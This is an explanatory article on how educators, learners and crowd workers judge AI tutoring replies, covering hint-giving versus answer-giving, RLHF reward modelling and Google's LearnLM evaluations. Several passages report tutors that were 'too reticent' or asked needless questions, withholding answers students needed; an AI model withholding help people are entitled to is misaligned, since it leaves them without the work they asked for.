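# Educators, learners and crowd workers as raters of AI tutoring replies

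## Tutoring replies, preference data and the people who rate them

An AI tutor is a chatbot that helps a person learn a subject through conversation. Most are general-purpose language models with extra instructions or training. A student asks a question or shows some working, and the tutor replies. Several different replies to the same student can all be correct, and which one teaches best is a matter of judgment, so developers ask people to rate them. These raters compare two replies or two whole conversations and record which they think is better. Their records are called preference data. Developers use this data to compare finished models and to train new ones, so later models tend to reply in the ways raters favour.

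Raters may be teachers, students, or crowd workers who have never taught anyone. They do not all favour the same replies, and even one person's choice can change with the wording of the question.

### Two replies to one mistake

Suppose a student is solving 2x + 6 = 14 and writes x = 10. The right answer is 4. The student most likely added 6 to 14 instead of subtracting it, got 20, and halved that.

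Reply A solves 2x + 6 = 14 by subtracting 6 from both sides to get 2x = 8, then dividing by 2 to get x = 4. This is a solution-giving reply, a tutor message that states the answer or works the whole problem. Reply B asks what the student could do to both sides to undo the +6. This is a hint-based reply, which uses a question, a cue or a partial step to leave the next step to the student. Both replies are short and mathematically sound, so a rater cannot choose between them on accuracy.

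The wording of the question can change which reply a rater prefers. Asked "Which is more helpful?", a rater will probably pick A, since it solves the equation and B doesn't, but one who takes "helpful" to mean "helpful for learning algebra" could pick B. "Which better helped you reach your goal?" is a question for the student, and the answer depends on the goal. A is better if the worksheet is due in ten minutes, but B might be better if there is a test tomorrow with no tutor in the room. To answer "Which shows better tutoring?", the rater has to apply a standard of good teaching, and most such standards favour B because they include some version of "don't hand over the answer too soon".

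The same person can judge a tutoring conversation differently as a student and as an educator. For *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), Google's LearnLM team, which adapts the company's Gemini models for teaching, had educators play the part of students with two AI models and then compare them. After a session with ChatGPT-4o, one educator wrote, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but added that it was no good at all as a tutor.

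Learners do not always want a tutor to give them the answer. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024), the LearnLM team's first report, describes interviews with three adults who were taking an online Python course. They did not want a tutor to give away too much, because they took pride in doing things themselves. The sample is small and rather favourable, since all three had a prior interest in coding, but it shows that being the learner does not determine which reply a person prefers.

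### The assistance dilemma

Research on tutoring does not show that hint-based replies always teach better, so raters who chose A were not necessarily wrong, and hiring raters who choose B is not necessarily the remedy. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who ran experiments with tutoring software for school mathematics and other subjects, coined the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem of deciding how much help a tutor should give and how much it should hold back for the student to learn most. A student who gets too much help copies down a step without practising it, while one who gets too little guesses, stalls or gives up.

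Koedinger and Aleven did not expect either side to win the long debate between direct instruction and discovery learning. They argued that researchers should instead identify the separate dimensions of assistance and find the best level on each, in a passage reproduced on the *Assistance dilemma* page of the wiki of LearnLab, a learning-science research centre. The best level depends on the lesson's goal and on what the student already knows relative to that goal.

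The algebra example shows why, because reply B gives too little help to some students and too much to others. A student who has never come across the idea of undoing an operation cannot answer it, and might learn more from reading a worked solution and then trying a similar equation. A student who has solved twenty of these equations and merely slipped doesn't need reply B to point out the faulty step. If told to put 10 back into the equation, this student would see that the left side comes to 26, not 14, and could look for the error alone.

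In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues define scaffolding as temporary support that makes a task more accessible, and over-scaffolding as support that lowers the task's demands more than the student needs. Their benchmark, TutorMoments, takes transcripts of real one-to-one tutoring, almost all of it in mathematics, and stops each at a point where experienced teachers saw an important decision for the tutor. A language model then takes over as tutor, while a second model imitates the student. When simply told to tutor well, models frequently over-scaffolded and rarely raised the difficulty when the student was ready for it. Scaffolding was still the right move more often than a harder push in the moments the teachers picked (738 against 260), but they picked moments they found interesting, so the ratio may not hold for a whole lesson.

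Zhang and colleagues also object to earlier benchmarks that favor one side of the dilemma. MathTutorBench relies on a scoring model trained to rate scaffolding above giving the answer, and MRBench marks a tutor down for revealing the answer. Under such a rule, reply B beats reply A for every student, including the one who cannot answer reply B.

Educators also notice that withholding answers can hinder learners. For *LearnLM* (2024), the Google team's second report, educators who had played students explained which of two tutors they preferred. Some complained that a rival model "just gave me the answer", while another found LearnLM "too reticent to help by giving answers" when the student plainly needed one. Users had earlier made the same complaint to Jurenka and colleagues, saying that early versions of their tutor asked needless questions, which slowed learning and caused frustration.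 The team steered later versions away from asking them.

Preferring hints is different from recognizing good tutoring. A rater who sees two replies but not the student's history lacks the information they should use to choose between them, and will probably pick the type of reply they generally like.

### From preferences to behaviour

The standard way to turn ratings into model behaviour has four stages. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to produce OpenAI's InstructGPT, as they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors based on a screening test and started from GPT-3, which had been trained only to predict text.

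In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, the contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. The training set held about 13,000 prompts. A tutoring team can do the same with example lessons. Jurenka and colleagues had teachers help write a small number of conversations that showed every teaching behaviour the researchers wanted. If such demonstrations are full of replies like B, the model will write similar replies.

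Next comes pairwise preference collection, in which the model produces several replies to the same prompt and people mark which they prefer. The contractors at OpenAI ranked sets of outputs, and any ranking can be split into pairs. Raters only have to recognise a good reply, so each judgment costs less to collect, and people who could not have written the reply themselves can take part.

The third stage trains a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, the reward r. The usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical method for ranking competitors from the results of their matches:

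P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The predicted probability is 0.5 if the two rewards are equal, about 0.73 if A's reward is higher by 1, and about 0.88 if it is higher by 2. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to every reward does not change the prediction. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, in practice by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the recorded pairs.

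The formula has no term for who did the choosing or what they were asked. Suppose 70% of generalist raters, meaning paid annotators recruited without any requirement of teaching experience, prefer reply A. A reward model that fits their choices puts A ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Suppose 70% of educators prefer B; fitted to them alone, the model puts B ahead by the same margin. Now pool the two groups. With three generalist judgments for every educator judgment, A wins 60% of comparisons and leads by about 0.41. With equal numbers the lead is zero, and the reward model treats the replies as equally good, a view that neither group holds. (The percentages are invented; the arithmetic is not.)

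The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. If β is the weight of that penalty, the ideal solution multiplies the starting odds of writing A over B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). Suppose the model starts out writing A and B equally often, and the reward gap is 0.85, as above. With β = 1, the trained model writes A 70% of the time, which is how often the raters chose it. With β = 0.2, the odds are about 70 to 1. Real training runs do not reach the ideal solution exactly, but a modest majority among raters can still lead the model to write the preferred reply almost every time.

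Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT as aligned to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values in general. They found that labellers who had contributed no training data liked its outputs about as much as those who had. This makes it less likely that the model had merely learned the quirks of 40 individuals, but it is no evidence about what a mathematics teacher would have chosen.

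Raters at this stage were often asked a deliberately loose question. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowd workers bring their own tasks to a model, such as answering questions or editing documents. At each step, the workers saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one. The researchers did not define "helpful" and mostly let the workers interpret it as they saw fit. That seems reasonable when someone wants a document edited, but it leaves open the point on which A and B differ for the student with x = 10.

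Jurenka and colleagues argue that this kind of training is one reason chatbots make poor tutors. A model optimised to be as helpful as possible in a single turn gives the answer away quickly and seldom asks a follow-up question. The argument is plausible and fits the formula, but preference data may not be the only cause. They also point out that the internet text that models first train on contains very little high-quality teaching, so a model might hand out solutions even if no rater had rewarded it for that.

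Bradley-Terry is also used in testing, where it converts head-to-head results into a ranking. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* ranks models this way from answers to the question "Which tutor demonstrated better tutoring?" The ranking was different when based on another question.

### Expertise, standpoint and question

When two groups of raters disagree about a tutor, three separate things may lie behind it.

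Expertise here means the rater's knowledge of teaching. Educator raters are recruited for their teaching or tutoring experience or their training in pedagogy, and the requirements vary by study. The *LearnLM* team asked for an advanced degree and at least two years as a tutor, while Zhang and colleagues' 27 annotators all had more than three years of experience teaching mathematics. Generalist raters are recruited without such requirements. Some studies also use subject specialists, who can check whether an answer is correct but may know little about how to teach a student to reach it.

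Standpoint is the rater's relation to the conversation. A learner rater has used the tutor to learn something, while an observer reads a transcript of someone else's session. The role-playing educator falls between the two, acting as a student and then rating the tutor. The educator sits through the tutor's questions as a student would, and may find them tedious, but already knows how to undo the +6 and cannot really be confused by it.

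The question that raters answer also varies, and can be about helpfulness, goals, teaching quality or something narrower. For the preference data that trained *LearnLM*, for example, raters judged how closely each reply followed a system instruction, the text that a developer or teacher sets in advance to specify how the model should behave.

Studies tend to change several of these together, as a few of the designs show.

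| Study | Who rates | Standpoint | What they are asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Crowd workers | User with a task of their own | Which reply is more helpful and honest |
| Jurenka and colleagues, tutoring sessions | Paid participants studying a video of their choice | Learner | "Overall, how good do you feel the tutor was?" |
| Jurenka and colleagues, transcript comparisons | Pedagogy experts | Observer | "In which conversation did the tutor better help the student?" |
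| *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, tutoring sessions | 189 educators and pedagogy experts | Playing a student | "In which conversation were you better able to achieve your learning goal?" |
| *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, transcript reviews | 206 educators and pedagogy experts | Observer | "Which tutor better helped the student achieve their learning goal?" |

The crowd workers at Anthropic and the educators who reviewed transcripts for Google differed in their training in pedagogy, their distance from the conversation and the wording of the question they answered. If the crowd workers favoured replies like A and the educators replies like B, nobody could tell which of these differences was responsible. The two Google groups of 2025 are much easier to compare. Both consisted of educators, both judged the same conversations, and the question changed little beyond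 swapping "you" for "the student", so the groups differed mainly in standpoint. To separate all three factors, a study would need eight groups, crossing two kinds of rater with two standpoints and two questions, and none of the designs in the table comes close to that.

The factors can also substitute for one another. Jurenka and colleagues asked their learners how good the tutor was at "not giving away answers/solutions to the exercises". A learner with no training in teaching can answer this well, because the question states the criterion that a teacher would already know. A written pedagogy rubric, which lists the teaching qualities that raters score a tutor on, does the same on a larger scale.

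### The LearnLM team's view of learners and educators as raters

In a table, Jurenka and colleagues give their view of the trade-offs between using learners and educators as raters. Learners are easier to recruit but cannot always judge pedagogy or accuracy. Educators are harder to recruit, but their judgments of pedagogy are the most valid. Novices are less likely to doubt what a tutor tells them, though they may be learning something. Less expert raters can judge single messages, but judging a whole conversation takes expertise in pedagogy. The team prefers that real learners, rather than people playing the role, hold the conversations with the tutor. It also gives a reason to consult both groups, which is that although learners use the tutor, educators decide whether to bring it into their teaching.

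These entries are the considered opinion of a team that had to design studies, not measurements. The claim about accuracy is easy to believe, since a student who thinks x = 10 is poorly equipped to catch a tutor's algebra mistake. The claim about pedagogy is harder to assess because it depends on what "good pedagogy" means. If it means what pedagogy experts approve of, then educators judge it best by definition, and a developer can't learn from the table whether the replies educators prefer teach more. If it means whatever helps students learn, then the claim could be false, and testing it requires data on learning. The team was less certain about training. In the report's appendix on reward models, it leaves open whether preferences should come from learners, educators or both, and how to combine them.

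Researchers can also check whether educators agree with one another, which requires no students. The usual statistic is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the disagreement observed among independent raters to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means more disagreement than expected by chance. When pedagogy experts rated individual messages from the team's tutor, Jurenka and colleagues obtained an alpha of 0.359. They note that Krippendorff discusses 0.80 as a possible threshold without making it a universal rule, and that other studies of AI dialogue have reported similarly low figures. One reason to expect low agreement in teaching, they suggest, is that several moves may be equally good at most points in a lesson.

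## The LearnLM studies: the same conversations judged by learners and by pedagogy experts

In three studies published between May 2024 and May 2025, Google's LearnLM team asked two groups to judge the same tutoring conversations: the people who had talked to the tutor, and pedagogy experts who read the transcripts. In the first study, the people talking to the tutor were learners, and they broadly agreed with the experts. In the later two, they were educators playing students, and they saw less difference between Google's model and its closest rivals than the experts did. Newer models have since replaced all those tested, so the rankings are out of date, but it still matters why the two groups differed and whether knowledge of teaching contributed.

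### Learners and experts on the first LearnLM tutor

In the May 2024 study, Jurenka and colleagues compared LearnLM-Tutor, a version of Gemini 1.0 further trained on teaching examples, to ordinary Gemini 1.0 with a tutoring prompt. They recruited learners on Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research. Each learner chose an academic video from a list that ranged from maths to public speaking, then spent 45 minutes with a tutor trying to master the material. The learners did use the tutor to learn, but they were paid £15 an hour and the session wasn't part of any course.

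Afterwards the learners answered seven questions, including how much they had learnt, how friendly the tutor was and how good it was overall. LearnLM-Tutor (n = 27) scored higher than Gemini (n = 33) on most of them. The only statistically significant difference was that learners who had used LearnLM-Tutor felt more confident that they could solve similar problems by themselves.

Pedagogy experts then reviewed these conversations one tutor message at a time. For each message, they judged which of nine teaching moves were called for, such as guiding the student to an answer or pointing out a mistake, and whether the tutor had made them. Jurenka and colleagues describe the pattern in the experts' judgments as similar to the learners'. The experts found LearnLM-Tutor significantly better than Gemini at keeping the student actively involved. They also seemed to find it less encouraging and worse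 at pointing out what the student had got right, but those differences could have been due to chance.

Learners and experts appeared to agree, but the study could easily have missed a moderate disagreement. With groups of 27 and 33, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is a large effect. The chance is lower still after the team's correction for testing several questions at once. Learners and experts also answered different questions. A learner's confidence and an expert's count of engaging messages might rise for the same reason, but one can't be used to check the other.

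The team also published scores for four earlier versions of its tutor, M0 to M3, alongside those for LearnLM-Tutor, which is M4.

| Average score | M0 | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: pedagogy of the tutor's messages | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Learners: how good at not giving away answers | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Learners: how much they felt they learnt | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
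| Learners: how good the tutor was overall | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

From M0 to M1, the score learners gave the tutor for not giving away answers fell from 0.61 to 0.44. Their overall score for the tutor rose slightly, from 0.79 to 0.81, and so did their sense of how much they had learnt. Learners seem to have noticed that the tutor was giving away more answers and not to have minded. Between M3 and M4, the tutor got better at holding back answers, but its overall score fell slightly.

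However, the biggest change in the table, from M1 to M2, suggests the opposite. The learners' score for not giving away answers nearly doubled, the experts' score rose from 0.59 to 0.89, and the learners' overall score also rose. All three later versions scored higher than both early ones on every row.

The table gives no margins of error and no count of learners for each of the earlier versions. Suppose each version had 30 learners, whose ratings had a standard deviation of 0.2. The difference between two versions would then have a standard error of about 0.05, so the rise of 0.02 in the overall score could easily be chance. The fall of 0.17 would be more than three standard errors, which is harder to dismiss, although anyone who searches a table like this for striking changes will find some. Learners probably did see M1 as giving away more answers, and there is no sign that they marked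 it down for doing so, but this doesn't show that they liked it better for that reason.

The learners' overall scores also varied little, with a range of 0.07 compared with 0.37 for the experts' scores. The comparison is rough because the two scales measure different things, but a developer would have had almost no basis for choosing between M0 and M4 from the learners' overall ratings. Perhaps learners can't see much of what experts look for, or perhaps people who have just spent 45 minutes with a friendly tutor rate it about four out of five regardless of what it does.

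### Generalists and experts on a quiz

In one part of the May 2024 study, generalist raters held a practice session with each of the two models, opening with a request such as "Quiz me about X", and said which model they preferred overall. At least two pedagogy experts then reviewed each pair of sessions and judged which was the better tutoring conversation. The generalists preferred LearnLM-Tutor by 2.13 to 1 and the experts by 2.11 to 1, or about 68% of the choices in each group.

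The generalists and the experts compared the same pairs of conversations, and the totals are nearly identical, but the two groups answered different questions. The generalists rated the sessions on things like helpfulness, ease of use and whether they had accomplished their goal, but were not asked about the teaching.

A quiz is also an easy case because someone who asks for one wants questions, so the tutor that asks them follows the request more closely and teaches better. The conflict between reply A and reply B, where the student wants to be told x and the teacher wants the student to find it, rarely comes up.

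Equal totals don't show that the generalists and the experts liked the same conversations. If each group picked LearnLM-Tutor 68% of the time, independently of the other, they would still agree on about 56% of pairs. The actual agreement rate would be more informative, but Jurenka and colleagues report only the totals.

### Educators playing students and educators reading transcripts

In the December 2024 study, the team replaced the learners with educators. Each educator followed a written scenario that gave the student's goal, personality and opening message. They played the same student twice, once with LearnLM, by then a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and once with another model. The models were unlabelled and appeared in random order. About three other educators, recruited to the same standard, then reviewed each pair of transcripts. The study produced 2,360 conversations.

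*LearnLM* gives two different counts of the educators who took part. It reports 186 role-players and 248 reviewers when it introduces the evaluation, but 168 and 228 when it describes the two stages, and it doesn't explain the difference. Some educators may have dropped out or failed a check, or one set of numbers may be a mistake. The findings don't depend on which counts are right, since each group was large either way.

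The reviewers preferred LearnLM to all three rivals, by 31% over OpenAI's GPT-4o, 13% over the original Gemini 1.5 Pro and 11% over Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These percentages are average strengths of preference, not winning margins in a vote. Reviewers used a seven-point scale from −3 to +3, where 1 means "slightly better". If 100% stands for the full 3 points, as it probably does, the average lead over Claude was a third of a point.

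The role-playing educators had no substantial preference between LearnLM and either Claude or Gemini 1.5 Pro. They preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o, which they also found less warm and less useful.

There is some doubt about which questions produced this result. In describing the role-players' answers, the team cites "Which tutor demonstrated better tutoring?", but that question does not appear in the printed version of their questionnaire. The four comparisons printed there cover which tutor they preferred, which adapted better to their needs, which conversation let them reach their learning goal, and which was the better experience. If the printed version is the right one, only the items on needs and goals closely match items in the reviewers' questionnaire.

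The role-players could also explain their preferences in their own words. The team coded a random sample of 203 of the 1,024 explanations by theme, without knowing which model each comment was about. In 94 of the sampled explanations the writer preferred LearnLM, and in 80 the writer preferred another model.

| Theme in the explanation | Writer preferred LearnLM | Writer preferred another model |
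|---|---|---|
| Gives away answers (or doesn't) | 34.0% | 18.8% |
| Challenges the learner | 33.0% | 16.3% |
| Keeps on topic | 21.2% | 10.0% |
| Conversation style | 31.9% | 36.3% |
| Amount of information | 20.2% | 25.0% |
| Clarity | 16.0% | 20.0% |

Educators who preferred LearnLM were more likely to mention tutors giving away answers. Judging by the published examples, this was usually because the other tutor had done so. The theme includes comments both for and against giving answers, so the 18.8% can't be read as the share of people who wanted more answers. Some did want more, such as the educator who found LearnLM "too reticent". Another, whose comment the team filed under amount of information, liked a rival because it "gave me everything I needed when I asked".

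The 15-point gap on giving away answers is probably real, although with samples this small its margin of error is about 13 points. The gaps of four or five points in the bottom half of the table could easily be noise, so they offer little support for the team's suggestion that people who preferred other models did so for their clarity or style. Even while playing students, then, many of these educators valued a tutor for holding back answers, but not enough, or not consistently enough, to put LearnLM ahead of Claude.

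The gap between role-players and reviewers appeared again in May 2025, in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*. In that study, 189 educators played students in 1,333 match-ups between AI models, and 206 reviewed the transcripts. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and two versions of GPT-4o, one of which, ChatGPT-4o, was then running in the ChatGPT app.

The reviewers put Gemini first for quality of tutoring. Excluding ties, it won 82% of match-ups against the older GPT-4o, 74% against o3, 71% against Claude and 61% against ChatGPT-4o. The reviewers also put Gemini first for helping the student reach the learning goal, but the role-players, judging how well they had been able to reach that goal themselves, rated Gemini and ChatGPT-4o equally.

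| Comparison | Educators playing students | Educators reviewing transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| LearnLM and GPT-4o, December 2024 | Preferred LearnLM | Preferred LearnLM (+31%) |
| LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro, December 2024 | No substantial preference | Preferred LearnLM (+13%) |
| LearnLM and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, December 2024 | No substantial preference | Preferred LearnLM (+11%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o on reaching the learning goal, May 2025 | Tied for first | Gemini first |

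A gap like this would matter a great deal in training. A reward model that fitted the role-players' verdicts on the learning goal would see nothing to choose between ChatGPT-4o's way of tutoring and Gemini's. One that fitted the reviewers' verdicts on better tutoring would put Gemini's ahead by ln(0.61/0.39), or about 0.45. With β = 0.2, as in the earlier example, a model that began by using the two styles equally often would end up using Gemini's about nine times as often. (This treats a whole conversation as if it were a single reply, which is a simplification.)

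### Why the reviewers saw a bigger difference

Both groups were educators, in the arena and in the December study, so knowledge of teaching can't explain the gap. The LearnLM team attributes it to students, who often find something immediately helpful that isn't pedagogically sound. That may well be true of students, but none took part in the arena. These results are therefore not evidence that teachers prefer hints while everyone else prefers solutions.

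The role from which the educators judged the sessions did differ. In the clearest example, one educator would have loved ChatGPT-4o "as a lazy student" but thought it no good as a tutor. Both verdicts were about the same session, so a difference in teaching knowledge can't explain why they conflict.

But the laziness may have come from the educators' instructions. In one scenario printed with the December study, a student has written a Python program that miscounts the letters in a sentence, and the educator is told to play this student as someone who wants "a quick fix without doing a lot of work". The tutor's system instruction, written as if by a teacher, tells it not to give the student the code and threatens to fire it if it does.

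An educator who stays in character as the student here has good reason to prefer the tutor that breaks its instruction, while a reviewer who has read the instruction has good reason to prefer the one that follows it. They could choose differently even if they agreed completely about how to teach Python. The arena used 49 scenarios of this general type. Not all of them create such a sharp conflict between what the student wants and what the teacher has instructed, but in those that do, the scenario itself causes part of the disagreement between raters.

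The role-players didn't all stay in character, either. One preferred GPT-4o because it "respected my time and situation" and supplied a fast solution. Another chose Gemini because "it forced me to think for myself much more", which sounds more like a teacher's judgement than a student's. The LearnLM team gave this conflict between playing a student and judging a tutor as its reason for having a separate group of reviewers. The role-players' average therefore mixes the two standpoints in unknown proportions, and real students' views could be further from the reviewers' than these figures suggest, or closer.

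Part of the tie may also have come from Gemini's slow responses rather than its teaching. Delay was a frequent complaint and Gemini's most significant drawback in a summary of the role-players' impressions. One person reported waiting ten minutes for a response, and at least one role-player preferred ChatGPT-4o because it was faster. The reviewers read transcripts, so they didn't have to wait for responses, and the summary of their comments doesn't mention delay. The team ran Gemini on experimental servers, so the delays may have been peculiar to the test. Without a count of the match-ups affected, it is impossible to say how much of the tie the delays explain.

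The wording of the question probably contributed less, at least in the arena, where both groups were asked about progress towards the learning goal in nearly the same words. The rubric may have mattered more. Reviewers had just scored each conversation on 25 pedagogy items, including one about not giving away answers too quickly, while role-players had no such list when they chose.

The system instructions also complicate the reviewers' verdicts. Every model in a match-up received the same instruction, which was fair, but in many scenarios a tutor that gave the answer was breaking the teacher's instructions as well as (perhaps) teaching badly. One reviewer complained that ChatGPT-4o "did not follow the developer's instructions and just gave all the answers". It's hard to know whether it lost the match-up for ignoring the instructions or for giving the answers. The result may not carry over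 to a chatbot used without such an instruction, as many students use one.

Chance is a less likely explanation for the tie. The arena had an average of 6.8 role-players for each pairing of models in each of the 49 scenarios, or about 333 match-ups per pairing. Since there were 1,333 match-ups in total, there must have been four pairings, which suggests that every match-up included Gemini. With 333 verdicts, a percentage has a margin of error of about five points, or somewhat more once ties are left out. If the role-players had favoured Gemini over ChatGPT-4o as strongly as the reviewers did on tutoring (61%), the results should have shown it.

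The gap is probably real, but it combines the effects of the student's role, the script that came with it, the waiting and the rubric. To help separate these effects, some reviewers could read the transcripts without seeing the system instruction or filling in the rubric, and some role-players could come back a week later to judge their own transcripts as teachers.

### Medical students and physicians

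An appendix to *LearnLM* describes a smaller study in which the two groups did differ in expertise. Eighteen medical students played learners in 50 medical scenarios, on subjects such as jaundice in newborns, and compared LearnLM with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nine physicians who teach then reviewed the transcripts. The physicians consistently preferred LearnLM, while the students had no decisive preference.

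The physicians' preference for LearnLM averaged +6.1% on better pedagogy and +6.8% on which model was more like a very good human tutor. The students' averages also leaned towards LearnLM on all four of their questions, and their strongest preference, +9.9% on which model was more enjoyable, was larger than either of the physicians' figures. These averages do not suggest that the teachers valued something the students missed.

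The students' results were less certain largely because there were fewer student ratings. The 290 conversations make 145 pairs, and each pair was rated by one student but typically by three physicians. If ratings varied equally within both groups, the students' margin of error would be about 1.7 times as wide as the physicians'. "No decisive preference" therefore means that the study didn't detect a clear preference among students, not that they thought the two tutors were equally good.

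The groups also used different criteria. *How Google's AI can help transform health professions education* (Schaekermann and Jhun, 2025) lists the students' criteria as overall experience, meeting learning needs, enjoyability and understandability. The physicians compared the models on pedagogy, resemblance to a good human tutor, following instructions, adapting to the learner and supporting the learning goal. Nobody knows whether the physicians would have found LearnLM more enjoyable or the students would have called it the better teacher.

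There is some reason to think they might have. In separate interviews by Schaekermann and Jhun, four medical students and four residents (doctors still in training) said they wanted an AI tutor to give constructive feedback and encourage questions and reflection. Google's pedagogy rubrics score much the same qualities. But medical trainees may be unusually keen to learn, as the three adults on the Python course were.

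### Google's stake and the later evaluations

In all three studies, Google tested its own models. The LearnLM team wrote the scenarios, partly from use cases that Google's product teams supplied, and chose the competing models. In the December study, the team tested LearnLM with system instructions about teaching, which it had trained the model to follow. Gemini 2.5 Pro summarized the raters' comments in the arena, although the team hid the models' names from it.

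These limitations don't make the results wrong. The raters didn't know which model was which, and the team published the role-players' tie alongside the experts' more favorable ranking. Google's public announcement, *Learn in newer, deeper ways with Gemini*, went further than the evidence by using the experts' preferences to support the claim that Gemini 2.5 was "the world's leading model for learning". An outside review, *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026), points out that the evaluation compared expert tutors' preferences and did not measure the models' impact.

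Google does not seem to have repeated the comparison with newer models. For *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (2025), the LearnLM team had pedagogy experts rate a system that rewrites textbook chapters to suit a student's grade and interests, and ran a separate experiment with 60 teenagers. The experts scored slides, quizzes and other components made from ten texts, while the teenagers studied a single chapter about the adolescent brain, so the two groups didn't judge the same material, and none of it was a tutoring conversation. Google's trial with the learning platform Eedi, described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), also involved both educators and students. However, the human tutors supervised LearnLM's messages, and the results for students cover whether they answered later questions correctly, not their opinion of the tutor.

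*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study from outside Google, examined AI tutors that prepared students for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. Several of the tutors were Gemini models. Fifty-one expert tutors compared the lesson plans and practice problems that the models wrote, and students could press a button to dispute the answer to a practice problem. In the quantitative sessions, the models whose practice problems the experts preferred tended to receive fewer disputes, with a rank correlation of 0.71.

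Learners and experts agree here too, though a student who disputes an answer is objecting to its correctness, not judging whether the tutor should have given it. Northcutt and colleagues scored the tutoring conversations with six fixed rules that check the text for particular teaching behaviours. The experts did not rate those conversations.

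## How crowd workers and students judge hints and full solutions

A few researchers outside Google have had teachers and students judge the same hints, and their results do not show a simple split in which teachers favour hints and everyone else favours solutions. No published study seems to have shown matched hint-based and solution-giving replies to two groups that differ only in their knowledge of teaching, and most of the closest studies include no full solutions. To prefer a hint to a full solution for a teacher's reasons, a rater must notice that the solution gives away the answer and count that against it, and these studies help to separate those two steps.

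### Noticing a disclosed answer and minding it

Reply A clearly discloses the answer by ending with x = 4, but other disclosures are harder to spot. In *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026), the researchers read 222 AI-written feedback messages and found that 29 (13%) suggested the right answer without stating it.

Raters may also disagree about what counts as disclosure. Suppose a student has not yet tried 2x + 6 = 14, and the tutor asks, "What do you get when you subtract 6 from both sides?" A rater who looks only for the answer, x = 4, would call this a hint. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) has a language model score a tutor during training, under a rule that treats this question as giving away as much as a statement would, because it names the key step before the student has tried anything.

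Preference data does not show whether a rater missed a disclosed answer or noticed it and didn't mind. For example, two groups could each see 100 replies containing the answer and reject 50 of them for different reasons. One group might notice only half of the disclosures and reject all of those replies, while the other notices every disclosure but minds only half. Practice at spotting disclosures would help only the first group, and the second might need to be asked a different question. The learners in Google's May 2024 study may have been more like the second group, since they noticed that one version of the tutor gave away more answers but did not give it a lower overall score.

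### Educators and students on the same tips

A study of quantum computing tips comes closest to testing the effect of raters' expertise alone. *LLM-Generated Tips Rival Expert-Created Tips in Helping Students Answer Quantum-Computing Questions* (Krupp, Bley and colleagues, 2024) collected two tips for each of four multiple-choice questions, one from physicists who lectured on the subject and one from GPT-4. Thirteen educators, all with PhDs and academic teaching jobs, and ten students rated all eight tips without knowing who had written them. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 with statements such as "The tip gave away the correct answer" and "The tip was helpful". Both groups could see the correct answers, so the students judged the tips as observers, much as the educators did.

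The educators thought GPT-4's tips gave more away than the physicists' did, while the students saw little difference. Both groups still rated GPT-4's tips as more helpful. The educators apparently did not mind the extra disclosure enough to prefer the physicists' tips, at least when asked about helpfulness.

A plot shows the difference between the groups, but Krupp and colleagues did not test it statistically, and with 13 educators and 10 students it could be due to chance. GPT-4's tips averaged about 150 words and the physicists' about 39, so the educators may have counted it against GPT-4 that its tips gave away more of the answer, but still preferred its fuller explanations. The written comments, which combine the two groups, are consistent with this. They mention giving away more of the answer 21 times for GPT-4's tips and 9 times for the physicists', and helpfulness 35 and 9 times, respectively.

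The comparison format may also have mattered. In a separate experiment, 46 people answered the same questions using one kind of tip or the other, and Krupp and colleagues found no significant difference in how helpful participants thought the tips were. GPT-4's advantage appeared only when raters saw both tips, as they do when producing preference data.

Length also mattered to programming teachers. In *Howzat?* (Brown, Weill-Tessier and colleagues, 2024), 44 Java educators compared hints for stuck beginners. For each of four unfinished programs, at least eight educators judged pairs from a set of 25 hints, some written by language models and some by experienced teachers. They were asked to determine "the best hint to give", without a detailed rubric. Hints of 80 to 160 words ranked four or five places higher than shorter or longer ones. GPT-4's quantum tips were in or near that range, and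 the physicists' were all under 80 words.

Of the 100 Java hints, 24 told the student exactly what to change in the code, but this hardly affected their rank. Brown and colleagues built a statistical model to predict each hint's rank from its features. Leaving out length raised the model's error by 23.9%, while leaving out whether the hint gave the fix raised it by only 0.5%.

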